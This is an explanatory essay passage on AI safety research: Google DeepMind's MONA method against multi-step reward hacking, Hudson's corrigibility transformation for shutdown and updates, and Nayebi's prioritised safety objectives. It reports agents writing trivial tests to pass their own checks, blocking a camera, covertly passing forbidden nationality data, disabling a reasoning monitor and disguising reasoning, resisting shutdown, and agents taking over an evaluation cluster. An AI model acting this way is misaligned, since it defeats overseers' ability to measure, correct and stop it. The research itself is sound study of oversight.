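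## What did experiments on short-sighted training with approval find?

Hugh can think about Christmas when he rates an order in October, even if Arthur cares only about the October rating. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method that similarly pairs a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted rater, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They presented it that July at a leading machine learning conference. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim. David Lindner, a member of the team, told Daniel Filan in a June 2025 interview that Christiano's essay already contained many of the relevant ideas.

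### What the agent learns to maximise

The team wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the designer would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step if it takes at least two steps and no single step would be enough. For example, Arthur might persuade Hugh on Monday to judge orders by the number of books, then order thousands of cheap ones on Tuesday.

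An ordinary reinforcement learner adds the rewards it expects later to the present one. In situation s, a MONA agent instead chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. If Arthur emails a wholesaler to ask for a discount, r_I is 0 because nothing has happened yet. Hugh might set r_A at 0.6 because he expects a polite request to work. The email keeps that score whether or not the discount arrives. Arthur can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value Hugh can see.

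Hugh doesn't have to detect a hack for this to work. Lindner reasoned that the first move of a hack usually looks odd to someone who expects the task to go normally. A rater who can't say what is wrong with it will still tend to score it a little below a sensible action, so training favours the sensible action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it gets for that action. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by setting that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a chain of arrows from the action, through the thing in question, to a score the agent is maximising. For an ordinary learner, today's action affects tomorrow's situation, which affects tomorrow's reward, so the agent has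 an incentive to control every later situation and reward. A MONA agent's score for today's action doesn't include tomorrow's reward, so no such chain runs through later situations or rewards.

If the forecasts are perfect, a MONA agent earns as much reward as any agent could. If r_A is instead the reward a human expert would go on to earn after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert and sometimes does better, which an agent that only copied the expert couldn't do.

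### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, a language model wrote the tests for its own code. This represented a future in which people rely on an AI to help measure its own work. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the tasks were short programming problems. Each attempt had two steps:

1. The model reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but has no instruction to check how much of the problem they cover.
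2. The model writes a program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, less a small penalty for long code.

The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it would otherwise have started out too good for training to improve it much. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the first step credit for the second step's reward.

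After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary model scored higher on the tests it had written but much lower on good tests the researchers had withheld.

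The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code score, so a model could afford to lose a little on its tests. Here is the comparison with made-up scores:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Share the program passes | Ordinary credit for writing them | MONA credit for writing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Ten easy copies | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

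Filan asked what would happen if the easy tests, which were also correct, scored as well as the varied ones. MONA would then favor neither. Lindner thought the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and said the team hadn't tried rating correctness alone. He considered this preference a fair imitation of a person's vague sense that ten identical tests are strange. That is plausible, but the result then depends on the rater marking down the first step of the hack, at least slightly.

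### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a puzzle on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 for *every* box, less 0.01 per move, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then getting both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 6 moves, it earns 0.94. If the hack takes 15, it earns 1.85.

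To produce the approval scores, the researchers first worked out a policy that solves the puzzle as intended. They then scored each move by the expected reward from following that policy from the resulting position. Since this policy would never take advantage of a blocked camera, blocking the camera brought no extra approval.

The researchers calculated the agent's best moves exactly for planning horizons from 1 move to the full 50. With a horizon of one move, which is pure MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. Once the horizon was long enough to include the reward from the hack, the agent blocked the camera. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view, longer horizons stayed safe.

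Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the puzzle, with ten runs of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

To test whether the MONA agent avoided the hack only because it never came across it, the researchers started training from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the habit away in all three runs, so it must change which behaviour is rewarded as well as what the agent happens to try.

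### Loans and auctions

The third environment tested whether an agent would pass forbidden information to its later self. Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised a loan application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

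The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor, so it must have been passing on the nationality covertly. Its reward fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA agent came close to the limit without exceeding it, and was unaffected by the same change.

The researchers later found that they had reversed the monitor's score in one version, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still kept nationality out of the text and passed it on covertly. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a developer could end up with hidden reasoning without penalising open reasoning.

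| Environment | Agent | Runs of each method | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writing | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | writes easy tests and bad programs | writes varied tests and better programs |
| Loan decisions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | uses nationality covertly | doesn't use nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | exact calculation, then a small neural network | 10 for the network | blocks the camera | pushes in one box |

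Another environment gave no clear result because ordinary training produced no hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of colluding but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA.

### How good the forecasts must be

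People's forecasts are never as good as the ones in the camera puzzle, so the researchers added random errors to the approval scores. The agent then needed a longer horizon to make up for the errors, but a longer horizon also brought it closer to discovering the hack. Lindner was surprised that, even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task properly and left the camera alone over a range of horizons, which he put at roughly five to fifteen moves. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle, but it avoided the hack better than it did with very noisy approval.

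Lindner called random noise a fairly benign kind of error because it is unlikely to repeatedly favour the first move of a subtle hack. A person's errors have patterns, which Arthur can exploit.

The more serious problem arises when approval depends on what actually happens, which is how the hacking returned when a frozen model made the loan decisions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

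- The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
- A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast.
- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result sets the approval.
- The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
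- The agent finishes the task in reality, which is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. A prediction market is riskier because its traders only care about being right. If the traders noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

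Filan concluded that MONA is safe if the overseer either doesn't foresee the hack's success or foresees it and understands how it comes about. It is dangerous when the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. Lindner agreed, but thought people would rarely be in that position. He gave a similar answer to Ngo's argument about the propaganda novel. He said the best possible strategy under MONA might still be a hack, but training moves by small local improvements and is much less likely to arrive at one.

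Filan then imagined an AI that accidentally makes a slightly intoxicating chemical. Its overseer expects to feel good and approve of the chemical later, so he approves now, and training pushes the AI towards stronger versions through a series of local improvements. Lindner gave no reason why this couldn't happen, but questioned how often it would.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

MONA will nearly always earn less of the measured reward, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. This is a real loss when that reward is accurate. The paper's example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to leading players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved of it. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that the experts watching hadn't dismissed the move, and that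 many surprising moves make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far past the amateur it could get. Lindner liked the idea, and expected MONA to go well beyond human ability in fields where judging ideas is easier than coming up with them.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They considered those systems' mistakes limited and detectable, and advised better monitoring first. That advice is harder to accept now that agents OpenAI was testing have taken over the cluster that ran their evaluation.

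MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattery, where a pleasing falsehood can win a high rating immediately. In the test-writing task, some models wrote programs that just listed the expected answer for each test. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. They argue that one-step hacks are easier to catch if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. Lindner would make the step as long as possible without giving the model time to do catastrophic harm or set up something people couldn't undo. Nobody knows how short the step would have to be for a very capable system.

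MONA also does not guarantee that a model will avoid longer hacks. It stops training from rewarding them, but the model may still pursue a goal it picked up in some other way. An agent can also stumble into a hack whose first step happens to be rewarded. The team tried to prove that looking less far ahead always makes high-reward plans less likely, but found a counterexample. In Lindner's version, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets a total of −91.

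### Replacing the perfect overseer

The camera experiment relied on approval scores from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced them with scores learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a move was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval score. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

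This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. His figures for the original agents come from the team's own data, so they confirm the published contrast but don't independently replicate it. Longer training might make the agent competent, or bring the hacking back.

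Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless recommends approval as a way to train short-sighted agents that can still plan, and calls this one of the few methods of its kind that researchers have tested on frontier AI. It adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. The tests on language models had only two steps, and Lindner said he most wanted a realistic demonstration, which the team had hoped for but not achieved.

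### If the agent can change itself or its rater

Suppose Arthur was trained with MONA and can edit its own code. It cares only about today's rating, so it has no reason to make its later self easier to please, to protect that self from damage, or to lower Hugh's standards by next month. But it still has a reason to influence Hugh, or the program that stores his ratings, if it can do so before he rates today's action.

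Rewrites also make it harder to assume that single steps are small. One command could replace Arthur's whole decision procedure, and everything the new version did would result from that step. To follow Lindner's advice about step length, Hugh would have to approve a rewrite in pieces he can judge, or stop Arthur from installing rewrites at all.

Trials would help Hugh find faults in a rewrite, but they can also lead him to rate it only by its results. If he favours whichever version performs best on last year's orders, Arthur will learn to propose versions that do well in trials for any reason, good or bad. It would be safer for Hugh to use the trials to understand what a version does and base his rating on that.

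Filan raised a related case where an AI sets up something else, such as a program or a company, to pursue a target. The overseer can see that it will probably hit the target, but not how. Lindner agreed that approving the plan because it will probably hit the target lets the outcome back into the rating, and said the team had no general answer. A profit-maximising successor to Arthur would be one example, since Hugh could easily foresee the profits but miss the cheated suppliers.

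None of these environments tested such a case. The test-writing agent set the standard for its own later work and the camera agent disabled a sensor, but neither could rewrite its own decision procedure. The raters were fixed programs that no agent could alter.

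## Can an agent be built to accept changes without seeking them?

An approval-directed agent needs somebody to judge every change it might make to itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a design that works without such a judge by converting almost any goal into a new one. An agent with the new goal pursues its task as well as before and accepts changes that people send it, but gains nothing by prompting people to make them.

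### The robot and the off switch

Suppose Hugh's shop has a delivery robot whose goal gives it 10 points for finishing its round. Hugh is about to press its off switch, which would leave it with 0. The robot can unplug the switch first, but the time this takes would lower its score to 9. Since 9 is more than 0, it unplugs the switch.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is 5, the robot still does better by unplugging the switch. If it is 12, the robot has a reason to make Hugh press the switch.

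Hudson's transformation works like this:

1. Give the robot a way to refuse an update, such as a shutdown request or a new goal, at no cost.
2. For each action, predict how much the robot would achieve by its original goal if it took that action and refused any update.
3. Use this prediction as the action's score, whether or not the robot really refuses.
4. Add a small bonus to every option that accepts updates.
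5. Have the robot choose the option with the highest score now and ignore all later scores.

With a bonus of 0.1, the robot's four options look like this:

| Option | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

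Once the robot can refuse shutdown without losing anything, unplugging the switch is wasted effort even under the original goal. The transformation then makes accepting shutdown slightly better than refusing, so the robot leaves the switch connected and shuts down when Hugh presses it.

In symbols, the score for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δi,

where Q is the predicted total reward under the original goal, δ is the bonus, and i is 1 if the robot accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them.

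The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives. If provoking Hugh into pressing the switch lowers its score by 2, the robot scores only 8.1 by doing so. A bonus of 50 would work equally well in theory, because it would add the same amount to the robot's score for both options in which it accepts an update.

The prediction must also be based on the assumption that the robot will keep refusing updates later. If the assumption were that the robot would accept tomorrow's shutdown, the robot could raise today's score by making itself refuse updates again. Under Hudson's rule, that change doesn't raise the score.

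All this applies only to updates through channels the designers chose, such as a particular button or code phrase. The robot may still resist a thief who tries to reprogram it.

### What Hudson proves

The main theorem covers any goal that places no value on the agent's having that goal. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if designated updates were guaranteed not to change it. The transformed goal meets this definition. Until the first update request arrives, the agent achieves its original goal exactly as well as it would have without the transformation. If people never let an update take effect, no other corrigible goal does better.

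The performance result assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. That assumption fails if people treat an agent differently once they know its goal, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more with a corrigible agent.

The transformed agent also lets people stop an action partway through. Hudson proves that, when an agent has a wide enough range of actions, only goals that score the action itself rather than its actual result have this property. Christiano's rule for Arthur has the same form, since Hugh rates an action in a situation.

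However, the robot's score leaves out everything that would follow from accepting an update. Even if Hugh is going to stop the robot at noon, it will plan as though it could work until evening, so it may be blocking a road when he stops it. Hudson suggests that the original goal can deal with harm caused by shutdown. But that goal would have to penalise being somewhere a shutdown would do harm, because the score never counts that harm.

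### Paying before the action takes effect

If the robot has learned to value its score rather than its deliveries, it might rewrite its goal so that everything scores 100, as a hedonistic agent would. This would raise its score immediately if its trainers calculated the score after the rewrite.

In Hudson's design, the robot receives its score after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect. The old scoring rule still applies at that point, as it does when an observation-utility agent judges a plan. The scores of 100 would come at later steps, which the robot ignores. Hudson proves that this removes an agent's incentive to change its goal deliberately, even if it has misunderstood its goal in this way, though it could still change its goal by accident.

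The argument also assumes that the agent considers only what its present choice will cause. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the work, Hudson calls this reliance on causal decision theory one of its biggest theoretical limitations. A robot might instead reason that all its past and future selves think as it does. If it inflates tomorrow's score, then yesterday's robot presumably inflated today's, so a policy of inflating scores benefits even a robot that cares only about today. A commenter pointed out that current language models can already reason in ways that depart from causal decision theory. Hudson expected training to discourage this and suggested training against it explicitly if necessary, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

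### Shutdown tiles and supervised fruit

Hudson tested the transformation in two simple grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32, and each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown attempt. One tile was a designated channel, whose requests the agent could refuse, and the other wasn't. The agent could also disable either tile by pressing a button. Hudson wanted it to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

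These are the results from 64 training runs of each method, with both tiles working at the start:

| Training method | Reached the goal | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 86% | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 86% | 11% | 75% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 48% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
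| Corrigibility transformation | 11% | 3% | 0% | 89% |

The transformed agent accepted nearly every request because the designated tile sent one only 90% of the time. When Hudson switched that tile off, the agent reached the goal in every run.

The comparison with large rewards is less informative. An agent that gets 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should accept shutdown, but this one refused in 75% of runs. It evidently hadn't learned which choice its rewards favoured, perhaps because all the agents had first practised refusing. It also never learned the fault that theory predicts for large rewards, which is to keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

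In the second world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Hudson tested the agents in worlds with different amounts of fruit.

| Training method | Accepted an update, most fruit | Accepted an update, least fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% |
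| Reward of 64 for accepting | 96% | 74% |
| No ability to refuse | 30% | 65% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 98% | 95% |

Taking away an agent's ability to refuse updates taught it to avoid supervised fruit instead. In the world with the most fruit, it lasted about ten steps before an update, compared with about two for the transformed agent.

### Telling a language model to act as if

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it found an intention to cheat. In one version, the models could disable the monitor and their goal was to pass without getting caught, and they disabled it 73% of the time. When Hudson instead stated the transformed goal in words, that rate fell to 1%, and the share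 of attempts in which models disguised their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

This is weak evidence for the transformation. The second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so most of the change may just come from following instructions. One model, Kimi-K2.5, also accounted for most of the disguised reasoning. Hudson expects training on the transformed score to work more reliably than a prompt, but hasn't tested this on language models.

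### No need to ask Hugh

Arthur predicts Hugh's rating, while the robot predicts how well it will achieve its own goal. In MONA, an overseer supplies a similar forecast. Hudson says in an informal account that a human could also supply the robot's forecast, but that this would make the agent meaningfully less capable.

Unlike Arthur, the robot has no reason to adopt the profit goal when Hugh comes to favour it, because doing so wouldn't deliver more books. It changes its goal only if Hugh sends the new one through a designated channel, so it can't repeat the mistake Arthur made while 95% sure that Hugh had been won over. But if Hugh does send the profit goal, the robot accepts it, even if he will probably regret it the next day.

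The robot judges other changes to itself only by how they affect the task. A faster route planner would mean more deliveries, so the robot would install it without asking. If the planner also had a hidden flaw that Hugh would have noticed, he wouldn't get the chance to object.

The robot also has no general reason to avoid methods that Hugh would hate. Hudson's informal account gives the example of an AI taking over the world to make paperclips. After the transformation, people could stop it by telling it to, if they noticed in time. Arthur would not have started if it had predicted Hugh's disapproval.

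Reward hacking remains a problem for the same reason. The robot learns from experience to predict what earns reward, so its predictions include any reward it could get by cheating. The language models in Hudson's test cheated about 92% of the time both with and without the transformed goal.

### When refusing isn't free

The transformation removes the reason to unplug the switch only if the robot can rely on its refusals. Suppose engineers have kept a hidden override that makes a refusal fail with probability q, and unplugging the switch also disables the override. Leaving the switch alone then scores 10(1 − q) + 0.1 and unplugging it scores 9.1, so the robot unplugs the switch if q is above 0.1.

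In an informal account, Hudson suggests predicting what would happen if the refusal *succeeded*. This restores the score of 10, but the robot still needs some experience of successful refusals to predict accurately. Hudson therefore says developers must let some refusals succeed during training, but conjectures that these could become steadily rarer. The requirement is uncomfortable because, if training fails and the robot keeps its original goal, its developers have given it a way to refuse their corrections without penalty.

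A commenter thought it would be safe to learn these predictions only in a simulation. Hudson replied that starting from a model that already understands the world would shorten the process, and that training outside a simulation is a problem for advanced AI in general.

Preventing an update must also lower the agent's score. If unplugging the switch had no effect on the score, both accepting options would score 10.1 and the robot might choose either. If unplugging it also saved electricity that the robot could use for deliveries, the robot would unplug it without any intention of avoiding shutdown. Hudson acknowledges both problems. Designers can build update channels so that disrupting them lowers the agent's score, but they would have to anticipate the side effects of everything the agent might do.

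### Which programs count as successors?

An agent that accepts updates could still build one that doesn't. Hudson's extended transformation gives the agent a free veto over updates to every agent it creates and to any agents those agents create. The transformation then scores each action as though the agent had used all its vetoes, and again adds a bonus for not using them. An agent therefore gains nothing by building a successor that people can't update.

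The robot might still prefer to build a successor that resists updates. If building one lowers its score by 0.5 and building a corrigible one lowers it by 1, it would choose the one that resists updates, for a score of 9.5 instead of 9. Hudson therefore adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or whose own successors might not be. According to the theorem, the transformed agent will never create such an agent, and will perform as well as the original goal would with the penalty included. This comparison doesn't count any benefit the agent gives up by avoiding forbidden successors as a loss.

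But the theorem assumes that designers know which actions create such agents. Training a neural network on an incorrigible goal clearly counts. It is less clear whether the robot creates an agent when it writes a script that reorders packaging, or when it persuades a courier firm to automate its rounds. If the designers leave an action off their list, the penalty doesn't apply to it.

Hudson doubts that anyone can define an agent completely, but hopes AI systems can learn the category from examples. Penalising too many actions would be safer than penalising too few, since it would only make the agent a little less useful. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that corrigibility needn't include successors, because designers can write a requirement about them into the agent's goal. They would still have to specify what the requirement covers.

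### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent several objectives instead of transforming one. In order of priority, they are to:

- wait for a person's permission before acting
- keep the off switch working
- tell the truth
- avoid irreversible effects
- do the task

Each objective has a numerical weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without permission, lying or causing irreversible effects. Hugh would again have to judge changes one at a time, but the agent would wait for his real answer instead of predicting it.

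For agents that create other agents, Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that the system ever acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible. The proof builds in inheritance by giving every new agent the same five objectives. If E measures the errors in learning and planning, relative to the gaps between the weights, the chance over T rounds is at most

E × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

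The theorem requires the discount factor γ to be below 1/9, so the agent must be nearly as short-sighted as Hudson's. This bound follows because every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, while the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight.

The limit also grows quickly. With γ = 0.1 and E = 0.00001, it is about 11% after five rounds but more than 100% after six. From then on the theorem guarantees nothing, though the agent might still behave well for much longer.

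An adversary might also replace the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety rules. The proof uses an agent that does nothing until an arbitrary program P finishes running, then does something forbidden. A program that could always determine whether such an agent ever breaks the rules could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

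Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if they designed it to be easy to check. A checker can also examine a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi argues that this is practical for tests of the length developers now run. But a checker that examines 1,000 steps will pass an agent that first misbehaves at step 1,001.
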